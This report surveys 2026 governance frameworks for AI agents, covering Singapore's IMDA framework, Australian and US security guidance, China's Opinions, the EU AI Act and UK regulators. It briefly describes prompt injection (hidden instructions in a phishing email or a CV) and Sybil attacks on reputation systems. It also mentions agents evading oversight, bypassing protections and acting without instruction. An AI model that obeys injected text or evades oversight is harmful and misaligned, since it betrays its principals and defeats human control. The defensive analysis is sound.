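# Governance frameworks for autonomous AI agents: what they require and which manipulation attacks they cover

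## AI agents and the documents that govern them

An AI agent uses an AI model to pursue a goal by repeatedly planning, acting through software tools and observing the results. If a user asks about flights to Lisbon, a chatbot returns text, while an agent with a browser and a payment card can compare fares, book a seat and add the trip to a calendar without further input from the user. Organisations already use agents to process documents, answer customers' queries and write code, and some agents have begun to interact with agents run by strangers on the open internet.

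When an AI agent acts with little supervision, somebody has to decide what it may do, when a person must approve its actions, who is responsible for any damage, and how a stranger can tell whether to trust it. Since January 2026, governments and security agencies have published frameworks on these questions (the term here includes laws, official guidance and standards). Most of the frameworks specifically about agents are voluntary. They also differ in how far they address deliberate manipulation, such as creating a false reputation for an agent, or carrying out an attack through several agents while each appears to behave normally.

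### How an agent works

The cycle of planning, acting and observing separates an agent from other uses of a language model. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, use the cycle as their test, and a system without it does not count as an agent for their purposes. (The authors work at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, and prepared the report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.)

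Suppose an agent's task is to find out why a website loads slowly. In the planning step, the model chooses a next move, such as reading the server's logs. In the acting step, the surrounding software carries out that move. In the observing step, the software feeds the log entries back to the model, which then plans again. This loop lets the agent change course when a first attempt fails, but it also means that a wrong conclusion from the logs becomes the basis for whatever the agent does next.

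Two pieces of software surround the model. The harness runs the loop that turns the model's outputs into actions and the outcomes back into inputs, and it may contain checkpoints that require a person's approval. The scaffold gives the model access to particular tools, memory and services. A company that buys its model from someone else and cannot change how the model reasons can still govern the agent by deciding which actions the harness will carry out and which tools the scaffold offers.

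When Reid and colleagues write that an agent "plans" or "negotiates", they mean that it produces outputs people would associate with planning or negotiating in a human, and they make no claim about its understanding or intent.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government body behind the country's AI guidance, lists the core components of an agent. The first four are the model, its instructions (the standing text that defines the agent's role and constraints), its memory and its planning. The list also includes tools, through which the agent affects anything outside itself, for example by writing to a database, controlling a device or making a payment. Protocols, also on the list, are shared formats for communication. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent Protocol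 connects agents to one another. Version 1.5 added controls, which restrain the agent, and logging, which records what it does.

Officials have not settled on one definition of an agent, as IMDA acknowledges. *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), defines an agent as an AI system that "perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal", and a footnote extends this to systems with only some degree of autonomy. The ministries also quote the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, in which an agent acts "to achieve its own goals". That wording fits badly with a system that books flights, since the goal came from the customer. China's definition, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, lists five capacities: perception,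 memory, decision-making, interaction and execution.

Taken literally, some of these definitions are very broad. Reid and colleagues point out that chess engines and self-driving cars also have agentic loops. The Singaporean guidance and the Australian work focus on agents that run on generative models, because these agents can take on almost any task that can be described in words.

### What an agent can do, and how freely it chooses

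Two agents with the same parts can pose very different risks. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on the tools it may use and the permissions on those tools. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can decide how to act towards its goal.

An agent's action-space depends partly on which systems it can reach. Some agents work only in a sandbox, a sealed environment from which they cannot affect any other system. Others can search and update their organisation's internal databases or use external services. Action-space also depends on whether an agent can change data or only read it. Agents that operate a whole computer through its screen and keyboard have an especially large action-space, since they can do whatever a person could do at the same machine, without a purpose-built tool for each action.

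Autonomy depends partly on instructions. An agent with a detailed procedure to follow has little to decide, and an agent with instructions to use its own judgement has a great deal. The other influence is human involvement, for which IMDA sets out four levels, drawing on work from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University:

- Agent proposes, human operates: a person reviews and approves every action.
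- Agent and human collaborate: the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and the person can pause it or take over at any time.
- Agent operates, human approves: the agent stops for approval only when something fails or a step is critical, for example the deletion of a database or a payment over a set limit.
- Agent operates, human observes: the agent needs no approval while it works, though people may audit its actions afterwards.

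The two middle levels differ mainly in which actions the organisation requires a person to approve. For example, a 50-dollar payment needs approval at the second level, but at the third, with a limit of 100 dollars, the agent can make it without approval.

Action-space and autonomy can vary independently, as IMDA illustrates with four versions of a software engineering agent. The most restricted version sees a list of files and must ask before opening any of them. The second can search and read every file at its own discretion to diagnose a fault, but cannot change anything or reach outside systems, so it has a lot of autonomy and a small action-space. The third can browse the web and modify files, but only with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure. The fourth browses, writes code, tests it and deploys new features independently.

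IMDA applies the same distinction in its advice on risk assessment. The scope and reversibility of an agent's actions affect how bad a failure would be, while its autonomy affects how likely a failure is. IMDA lists access to external systems as a factor in both severity and likelihood. An agent with such access can leak data or overwhelm another service with requests, and it also takes in material written by strangers.

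### Principals and prompt injection

An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, such as a traveller whose agent books flights or an insurer whose agents process claims. Reid and colleagues use "authorisation" to mean ensuring that each agent acts with a mandate from a principal. The mandate must also hold when an agent starts other agents to handle parts of a task, and the first agent should generally pass on no more than a subset of its own permissions.

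Attackers can interfere with this relationship because a language model receives both its principal's instructions and the material it works on as text. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its principal. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* describes an agent that monitors a mailbox and downloads malware after receiving a phishing email with a malicious prompt inside it. In the indirect form of the attack, the hostile text enters the agent's context through a web search or another outside source.

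The Australian agency wrote this guidance with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The six agencies consider prompt injection one of the main ways to make an agent act against its owner's interests.

The two American agencies drew a different boundary in October 2026, when they published a set of practices with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. The subject of NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's policies or safeguards. Under that definition an action that follows from a prompt injection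 counts as instructed, because an adversary gave the instruction. The October practices therefore centre on agents that stray by themselves, and an organisation worried about outsiders who steer its agents needs other guidance alongside them. (The three bodies write "super intelligence" where other documents have "AI". Their definition would fit an ordinary agent of 2026, with a generative model, scaffolding software and tools.)

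### Several agents, and who governs them

A multi-agent system is two or more agents that can affect what each other does or knows. The agents may message each other directly, but sharing a folder or calendar is enough. Copies of a single design can form such a system, since each running copy has its own context and behaves as a distinct agent. IMDA describes three common arrangements. Agents may work in sequence, each taking the previous agent's output as its input. A supervising agent may call on specialists. Or agents may work at the same time and hand tasks to each other as needed, which engineers call a swarm.

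Testing each agent separately does not show how the agents will behave together. IMDA gives the example of a customer support agent that offers refunds to close complaints quickly, alongside a revenue protection agent that blocks refunds above a threshold. Both follow their instructions, and the customer gets contradictory answers. Such cases complicate attribution, the tracing of an outcome to the agents and principals whose actions produced it. Attribution depends largely on good records when there is one agent, but with several, investigators may have to reconstruct a chain of actions. Reid and colleagues argue that some outcomes have no single point of failure.

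It is less clear how common such systems are. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in online retail, insurance and finance, among others, and reported that, as of mid-2026, organisations had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose. Coding tools that start several worker agents in parallel were an exception. Most customer-facing agents had narrow tasks and strict limits. These findings rest on a modest number of conversations, and they may already be out of date because the market changes by the month. Consumers had meanwhile begun to run broad, loosely supervised agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and these agents were starting to appear as "users" of companies' services.

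An organisation's options for dealing with a failure between agents depend on who controls the other agents. Reid and colleagues therefore sort deployments by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents, into singular governance, federated (shared) governance and open environments.

Under single governance, one organisation governs all the agents. An insurer's internal claims pipeline is a typical case. The insurer sets every agent's objectives and permissions, controls the network they run on, and trusts the agents because it knows where they came from. Failures tend to come from errors that cascade from one agent to the next, or from behaviour that emerges only when agents work together.

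Under shared governance, several organisations accept common rules. They may agree on these rules among themselves or join a marketplace whose operator sets them. Each participant still governs its own agents but cannot inspect or correct the others', whose owners may have reasons to act against its interests. Participants therefore have to trust the common framework and whoever administers it.

Under open governance, no authority covers all the agents. An agent on the public internet has nobody to vouch for the unknown agents it deals with, so the sensible default is to distrust them and to contain and check every interaction. Participants can create basic order by adopting the same voluntary standards and building public infrastructure to support them.

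An organisation enters the shared or the open setting by deciding to deploy agents there, regardless of its technical ability. Doing so adds new risks to the existing ones. A company that sends an agent into a marketplace still has all the problems of its internal agents, and it needs other parties' cooperation to deal with the new problems.

Agent registries and reputation systems become more important as agents deal with parties they don't know. An agent registry lists recognised agent identities so that others can check an agent against it. A reputation system turns reports of an agent's past conduct into a signal that helps others decide whether to deal with it. The insurer has little use for either inside its own pipeline, but a buyer's agent that meets an unknown seller's agent may have no other way to judge it. Dishonest sellers therefore have a reason to corrupt the reputation signal,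 for instance by posing as many independent customers (a Sybil attack).

### The main documents

Of the eight most relevant documents, only the EU AI Act is binding law, and it covers AI systems in general. All official documents written specifically for agents are guidance, policy or analysis. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) is a programme of work that will contribute to standards but contains no rules of its own.

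| Document | Issuer | Date | Audience | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model framework for agentic AI | IMDA, Singapore | Version 1.0: 22 January 2026. Version 1.5: 20 May 2026, updated 5 June | Organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them | Voluntary guidance |
| Guidance on careful adoption | Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies | May 2026 | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Voluntary recommendations |
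| Agent standards initiative | NIST, United States | 17 February 2026 | Industry and standards bodies | Programme for voluntary guidelines |
| Key practices for incidents | NIST, NSA and CISA, United States | October 2026 | Organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents; possibly deployers | Voluntary |
| Implementation Opinions on agents (translation: Geopolitechs) | Three Chinese government bodies | 8 May 2026 | Regulators and industry | Government policy |
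| AI guidelines for business, version 1.2 | MIC and METI, Japan | 31 March 2026 | Businesses that develop, provide or use AI | Non-binding "soft law" |
| Report on multi-agent systems | Gradient Institute (Reid and colleagues), for an Australian government department | 10 August 2026 | Deploying organisations, policymakers, researchers | None |
| EU AI Act | European Parliament and Council | 2024 | Providers and deployers of AI systems, among others | Binding law |

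Singapore's framework has the widest practical scope of the agent-specific texts. In its announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the country's digital ministry (MDDI) describes the framework as guidance for companies and the first comprehensive guide of its kind. For version 1.5, IMDA drew on feedback from more than 60 companies and added a discussion of systemic and multi-agent risks.

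IMDA groups its advice under four dimensions. The first is to assess and bound the risks before deployment by choosing suitable uses and limiting the agent's access to tools and data. The second is to make humans meaningfully accountable, with clear responsibilities inside the organisation and towards vendors, and checkpoints that require human approval. The third is to apply technical controls and processes, from design and testing to monitoring after launch. The fourth is end-user responsibility, which means users should know what an agent can do and which data it can access, and employees should be trained to supervise it. IMDA intends the four as a cycle, so an organisation that finds an anomaly during monitoring should return to its risk assessment. IMDA also acknowledges that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale.

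The six cyber security agencies are more cautious. They recommend that organisations never give agents broad or unrestricted access, and that they use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest checking whether a repetitive process is worth keeping before handing it to an agent. IMDA's examples, by contrast, include agents that make payments and need human approval only above a set amount. A bank that wanted to follow both documents would have to meet the agencies' stricter recommendations, but these are advice, and ignoring them does not by itself break any rule.

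NIST's initiative has three strands: industry-led standards, open protocols, and research into agent identity and security testing. Much of the work so far has been preparation. A month before the launch, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) invited comments on how to secure agents. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, by Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, later gave an overview of the replies. NIST also asked for comments on a concept paper about agent identity and authorisation. Two staff articles have since addressed that subject. Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) argued in August for a strong identity foundation, and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed in October.

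The October practices on control incidents are more concrete, with ten steps across five stages (prepare, detect, respond, recover and report). The three agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents on long tasks. Although such standards are voluntary, the law firm Pillsbury advises institutions to take part early because the standards may come to influence procurement requirements and supervisors' actions.

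China's Implementation Opinions are harder to classify. The Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued them jointly, and the state news agency Xinhua calls them guidelines in *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Much of the text assigns work to officials and industry, such as developing standards, studying the architecture of an "intelligent internet" and exploring registration platforms. It also sets out tiers of governance. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide which uses of agents to permit, and to apply filing requirements, tests and product recalls under existing law. For everyday office and entertainment uses, the three bodies rely mostly on companies' self-assessment and on platform rules. The Opinions set no date by which companies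 must comply, so their force will depend on the measures that follow. They also promote agents more openly than the other texts do, listing 19 areas of application that include credit approval, medical diagnosis and the dispatch of electricity. The six agencies' advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks would exclude many of these.

Japan's guidelines cover AI in business generally, and only a small part concerns agents. MIC and METI say the guidelines are not legally binding, but warn that a company may lose business if society judges its efforts inadequate. The Oh-Ebashi Newsletter (2026), from a Japanese law firm, summarises the appendices' material on agents. The ministries warn that, among other risks, agents may act in unintended ways, create new openings for attack and be harder to control. They advise companies to build in human judgement and give each agent only the access it needs.

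The Gradient Institute's report has no legal force. The Australian government paid for the work, but publication does not commit the government to anything, according to a disclaimer. For each type of failure, Reid and colleagues suggest possible controls and identify who could apply them, but leave the choice to the deploying organisation. They also exclude failures in which a human principal breaks rules it had agreed to, which limits what the report can contribute on deliberate fraud among members of a shared marketplace.

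The EU AI Act applies directly in every member state, and authorities can fine companies that break it. It regulates AI systems and general-purpose models but has no separate category for agents. An agent comes under the Act if it meets the general definition of an AI system, which allows for varying levels of autonomy. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which places an AI system on the market or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. If a retailer buys a customer service agent from a software company to handle complaints, the software company is normally the provider and the retailer is the deployer.

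## Duties that existing law places on agents

The duties that the EU AI Act places on an agent depend on what the agent is for, who supplies it and whether anyone has changed it since. The United Kingdom has no equivalent act, so its regulators apply existing financial, consumer and data protection law. Several US states have passed AI laws, but these mainly bind the companies that train the most powerful models.

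### Why an agent counts as an AI system

Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that agents satisfy every part of this definition. "Varying levels of autonomy" covers both agents that ask permission before every action and agents that never ask. Agents that build up memory or revise their plans show the adaptiveness the definition allows for, and an agent that sends an email or moves money influences its environment.

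In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission also treats agents as AI systems, because they typically contain a general-purpose model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) and have some form of interface.

When an agent is built on another company's model, the EU AI Act regulates the agent and the model separately. The rules for general-purpose models bind the company that provides the model, while the rules for AI systems bind the agent's provider and deployer. For example, a start-up that builds a customer service agent on an OpenAI model has to follow the system rules and relies on OpenAI for documentation about the model.

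### When an agent is high-risk

Most of the Act's demanding requirements apply only to high-risk systems, and whether an agent is high-risk depends on its intended use. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs a third-party safety assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, machinery and lifts. A system can also be high-risk because it is intended for use in a sensitive area listed in Annex III, such as critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit scoring, law enforcement or migration. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent that screens CVs must meet the full set of requirements, while an agent with the same architecture that summarises meeting notes has only transparency duties.

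The Act makes an exception for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm, such as those that don't materially affect decisions. The exception does not cover systems that profile people.

On 19 May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on how to classify systems. They are not binding, and the law firm Paul Weiss still described them as a draft in July, but they are likely to influence how national regulators read the Act. *AI Act Update*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), explains that regulators may infer a system's intended use from promotional materials and technical documentation. A contract term that forbids high-risk uses is not enough by itself if the company's marketing suggests such uses.

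According to the law firm Arthur Cox, two further points in the draft matter especially for agents. First, a high-risk system remains high-risk when humans are involved, even if a manager approves each of the agent's decisions, because approval does not change what the system is for. Second, the Commission proposes to assess complex systems as a whole. Several AI systems that together materially influence a decision about an individual would count as a single system, as would agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. This would prevent a provider from dividing one sensitive task among several agents and arguing that none of them was high-risk.

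### When a deployer becomes a provider

The provider of a high-risk system carries most of the duties, so companies have good reason to care which role they occupy. Article 25 sets out three ways in which a deployer, importer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system.
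- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

A change of purpose is the easiest of these to trigger by accident with an agent, because it may take only a new instruction. If a bank buys a general office assistant and later instructs it to assess the creditworthiness of loan applicants, the bank has changed the assistant's purpose and now has a provider's duties for it.

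The original supplier keeps some responsibility. It must define and document what its product is for, and a provider of a high-risk system must also assess reasonably foreseeable misuse. Nannini and colleagues describe the dilemma this creates for companies that sell general-purpose agent platforms and cannot predict how customers will use them. Such a company can exclude sensitive uses, both by contract and by technical means, or design for the strictest requirements its customers might foreseeably trigger. The Commission's draft makes technical exclusions more important, since contract terms may not be enough.

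### What a high-risk agent needs

A provider must meet essential requirements before it sells a high-risk system, and must keep meeting them afterwards. Article 9 requires continuous risk management covering health, safety and fundamental rights. Nannini and colleagues argue that, for an agent, this process has to take the level of autonomy into account, so the provider needs to establish which actions the agent can take alone and which need a person.

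Article 12 requires that the system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that others can later trace what happened. For a conventional scoring tool, a log of inputs and scores may explain much of what the tool did. An agent's final output shows much less about how the agent produced it, so a useful log would also include the tools it called, the material it read and any approvals it received.

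Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to disregard its output or stop it. The deployer then has to assign this work to people with the necessary competence and authority. Oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the level of autonomy and the context. Nannini and colleagues suggest that the same kind of decision may need different oversight on different occasions, depending for example on the model's confidence and on who is affected. They also warn that agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, may evade oversight. (Voluntary guidance on human approval is often more specific than Article 14 about which actions need it.)

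After the sale, the provider must run a post-market monitoring system to collect and analyse data on how the product performs in use, and must report serious incidents to the authorities. The Act also requires data governance, technical documentation, a quality management system and, under Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

These requirements are fairly general, so the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are developing harmonised standards that are supposed to make them usable. The standards are voluntary, but once they appear in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will presume that a provider who follows them complies with the corresponding requirements. Of the seven main standards, only the one on quality management had completed its public enquiry by early 2026. The committee was still reviewing more than 400 requests for reconsideration on the risk management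 draft alone. Nannini and colleagues report that The Future Society concluded the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

### Duties that apply to ordinary agents

Providers and deployers of agents outside the high-risk category still have legal duties. The transparency duties in Article 50 are the most widely relevant. If an agent interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. The law firm Cobalt says that these duties apply from 2 August 2026 despite delays elsewhere in the Act, and that a voluntary code of practice on marking content is meant to help companies comply.

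Article 50's duty to disclose an interaction protects only people. When a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's agent and no person reads the exchange, neither agent is required to identify itself to the other under that article.

The Act also prohibits some practices, two of which the Commission considers particularly relevant to agents: harmful manipulation, and the exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age or disability. Providers may need to build in safeguards against both. For example, a sales agent instructed to maximise revenue might learn to pressure confused elderly customers without being told to. Because these prohibitions concern AI systems that manipulate people, they do not cover an attacker who manipulates an agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page or inflating another agent's reputation, unless the attack also manipulates or exploits people in one of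 the prohibited ways.

### Duties on the underlying models

All providers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation for authorities and for companies that build on the models, with some exceptions for open-source models. They must also have a policy to comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. They must evaluate the models, test them adversarially, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that define this category if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (individual calculations), but the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. According to the Commission, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in such a designation. The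 voluntary Code of Practice also lists autonomous capabilities and agentic use among the things model providers should consider when managing systemic risk.

These duties do not replace those of the company that builds the agent. If the agent is high-risk, its provider should obtain the model's documentation and account for the model's known limitations in its own risk management. A company that fine-tunes a model may also become a model provider itself. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, it has to use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. Few companies that adapt a leading model for an agent will come close to that threshold.

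### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

High-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law entered into force on 27 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from an information site, puts the delay at 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 months for Annex I products, and notes that the EU did not roll back anything already in force. The amendment also gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. It added two prohibitions, which the Slovenian regulator AKOS describes as bans on AI systems that generate material depicting child sexual abuse or intimate images of people without their explicit consent.

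| Duties under the EU AI Act | Main parties bound | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions on harmful manipulation and exploitation of vulnerabilities | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose model duties | Model providers | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency (Article 50) | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| Prohibitions on non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2026 |
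| High-risk duties, Annex III uses | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, Annex I products | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

The delay gives the standards bodies time to finish, but it also lets companies use agents for hiring or credit scoring for another year before the Act's main safeguards for those uses apply. Until then, people affected by these agents must rely largely on data protection, employment and consumer law.

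### A recruitment agent that also books travel

Suppose a software company sells an agent to a hotel group that receives thousands of job applications a year. The agent reads each CV, scores the applicant against the job description and invites the highest scorers to an interview. It then books their train tickets and rooms with a company payment card.

The agent is an AI system because it decides how to act on its inputs and its actions affect the outside world. It is high-risk because screening applicants is one of the employment uses in Annex III, even if a human recruiter makes the final choice. Simon and colleagues report that, under the Commission's draft, "recruitment or selection" is broad enough to cover drafting job descriptions and expressly covers suitability scores that a recruiter later reviews. The exception for systems without significant risk is unlikely to apply, because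 scoring applicants on their personal characteristics is a form of profiling.

Booking travel would not be high-risk by itself. Nannini and colleagues class it as a personal assistant task, and such tasks normally trigger transparency duties and data protection law. But because the same agent does both jobs here, the software company should expect the high-risk requirements to cover the whole product. Its risk assessment would have to consider how the two functions interact. For example, instructions hidden in a stranger's CV could cause the agent to buy something with the payment card it holds.

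The company could try to separate the functions by selling a screening agent and a booking agent. If the booking agent receives only a list of people the recruiter has already invited, it doesn't influence who gets the job and could probably stay outside the high-risk category. But if the booking agent sends fares back to the screening agent, which then favours applicants who live nearby, both agents would influence the selection, and under the Commission's draft they would count as one system.

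The software company is the provider and the hotel group is the deployer. The hotel group would become a provider if it sold the agent to other employers under its own brand, or if it had bought a simple travel assistant and then instructed it to rank CVs. The supplier of the underlying model has separate duties in either case.

From 2 December 2027 the software company will have to manage risks such as biased scoring, make sure the agent keeps adequate logs, give recruiters a practical way to overrule it, and monitor its performance after the sale. The hotel group will have to appoint competent people to oversee the agent, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

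Some duties already apply. An applicant who chats with the agent and a hotel receptionist who answers its emails must both be able to tell that it is an AI system. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have significant effects. If the agent rejects most applicants before any recruiter looks at them, the hotel group already risks breaching the GDPR, whatever happens under the AI Act in 2027.

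### Agents whose behaviour drifts

The example assumes that the agent has not changed since its provider assessed it, but an agent can change without a software update. The recruitment agent might record which candidates recruiters preferred and gradually come to favour people from two or three universities. The supplier of its model might release a new version, or a connected database might start to return different information.

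The Act requires a new assessment when a system is substantially modified. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after the sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the essential requirements or alters the intended purpose. A system that continues to learn does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider determined and documented in advance.

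Applying this distinction requires knowing what changed. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. If the provider of the recruitment agent cannot reconstruct why the scores shifted, it cannot show that the shift was among the changes it had planned for. Its risk assessment and the instructions recruiters use to supervise the agent may also no longer match how the agent behaves.

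The Commission considers the existing definitions "sufficient to cover AI agents", so the rules for systems and models apply to agents without amendment. Nannini and colleagues agree that the definitions cover agents, but doubt whether a certain kind of agent can comply. The Commission's answer does not address that doubt or discuss drift, and it calls the Commission's views on agents "only preliminary". It also says that the AI Office will consider strategies for the risks from agents if necessary, and that a recent call for tenders included work on evaluating agents' safety and security.

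The conclusion about drift applies only to agents that are both high-risk and untraceable. A provider could make compliance much more plausible by keeping the model version fixed, clearing the agent's memory between applicants and recording every change to its tools, although customers would lose some of the adaptability that makes agents attractive. It is unclear how much unplanned variation an authority would tolerate in an agent with good logs. No authority has had to decide this under the high-risk rules, and none will before December 2027.

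Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers begin with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This seems sensible however the question of drift is resolved, because these facts largely determine which laws apply. The recruitment agent's inventory would include the payment card and the booking services, which a description of it as "CV screening software" would leave out.

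### The United Kingdom: existing law, several regulators

In the United Kingdom, the duties on an agent depend on which existing laws apply to its activities. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, a joint statement that four regulators published on 30 October 2026, explains how existing legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents and how the regulators will work together as use of these agents grows. It does not create new law. The four regulators are the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commission (the data protection regulator, still known as the ICO) and the communications regulator Ofcom, which coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF).

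The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) states that a business using AI agents to deal with customers is responsible if an agent does something illegal. The law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that businesses answer for their AI agents in the same way as for human agents. The CMA's guidance is not legally binding, but it explains consumer law that businesses must follow.

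The FCA followed in November with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which covers financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that go beyond giving information and move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Activities such as payment services, credit broking and financial advice may require authorisation, even if the company providing them calls itself a technology provider. The FCA has said it will use its powers against unauthorised services if necessary.

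A product can also become subject to regulation after launch. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an application that at first only presents financial information and later gains other functions. If a budgeting app that displays account balances added an agent that pays bills, for instance, its developer would have to check again whether it needs authorisation. The change-of-purpose rule in the EU AI Act has a similar effect, but the UK test is based on the activity and applies whether or not the product contains AI.

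Authorised firms and their senior managers remain responsible for compliance even if another company supplied the agent. The FCA expects firms to understand how autonomous their systems are, what risks these create and which controls would work in real time and under stress. Firms must also follow the existing Consumer Duty, which requires them to avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support their financial objectives.

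The FCA also expects firms to prepare for agents that belong to their customers. According to Albu, a firm should work out how to tell when it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. It should then consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent, and what liabilities this could create. The FCA's consumer guidance, as Business Quarter describes it, mentions that customers can approve each transaction or let an agent operate within preset limits. Firms still have to decide how to verify an agent's identity and authority, which is difficult without a common way to identify agents.

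In a statement on 8 October 2026, the Information Commission said it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) describes reported cases in which agents bypassed protections and used unauthorised channels, and some reached external systems such as the AI platform Hugging Face. Richard Nevinson, the regulator's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy was no excuse for poor compliance. The regulator has not announced that any of the companies broke the law in these cases.

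On the same day, the regulator opened a six-week call for evidence. According to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026), its six themes included agent security, logging and who counts as the "controller", the party that decides why and how to process personal data. Rijo's *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (2026) lists some of the more technical subjects, such as tamper-evident logs, separation between sessions, and six-part agent identifiers. The answers will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which would carry more weight than ordinary guidance because courts must take relevant provisions into account. For now, the questions show which controls interest the regulator, but they don't oblige companies to adopt any.

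In a letter to ministers dated 16 November, the four regulators set out what they expect of firms that bring personal agents to market (DRCF, 2026). They complained that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). Loosemore also points out that no senior figure in government has published a position on agents that use public services on behalf of citizens. These regulators are not well placed to fill that gap because they are mostly concerned with harm to consumers. A mistaken benefits claim can be much harder to put right than a mistaken purchase.

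The advantage of the UK approach is that existing law already applies to agents, without a new statute. A company with a payment agent already needs to consider financial regulation, consumer law and data protection. However, it must piece its duties together from several regimes, and much of what regulators have said about agents describes how they expect companies to comply and has no separate legal force. Ashurst, another law firm, adds that the UK's growing divergence from the EU will significantly affect companies that operate in both markets.

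### US state laws on frontier models

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with similar publication duties and a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

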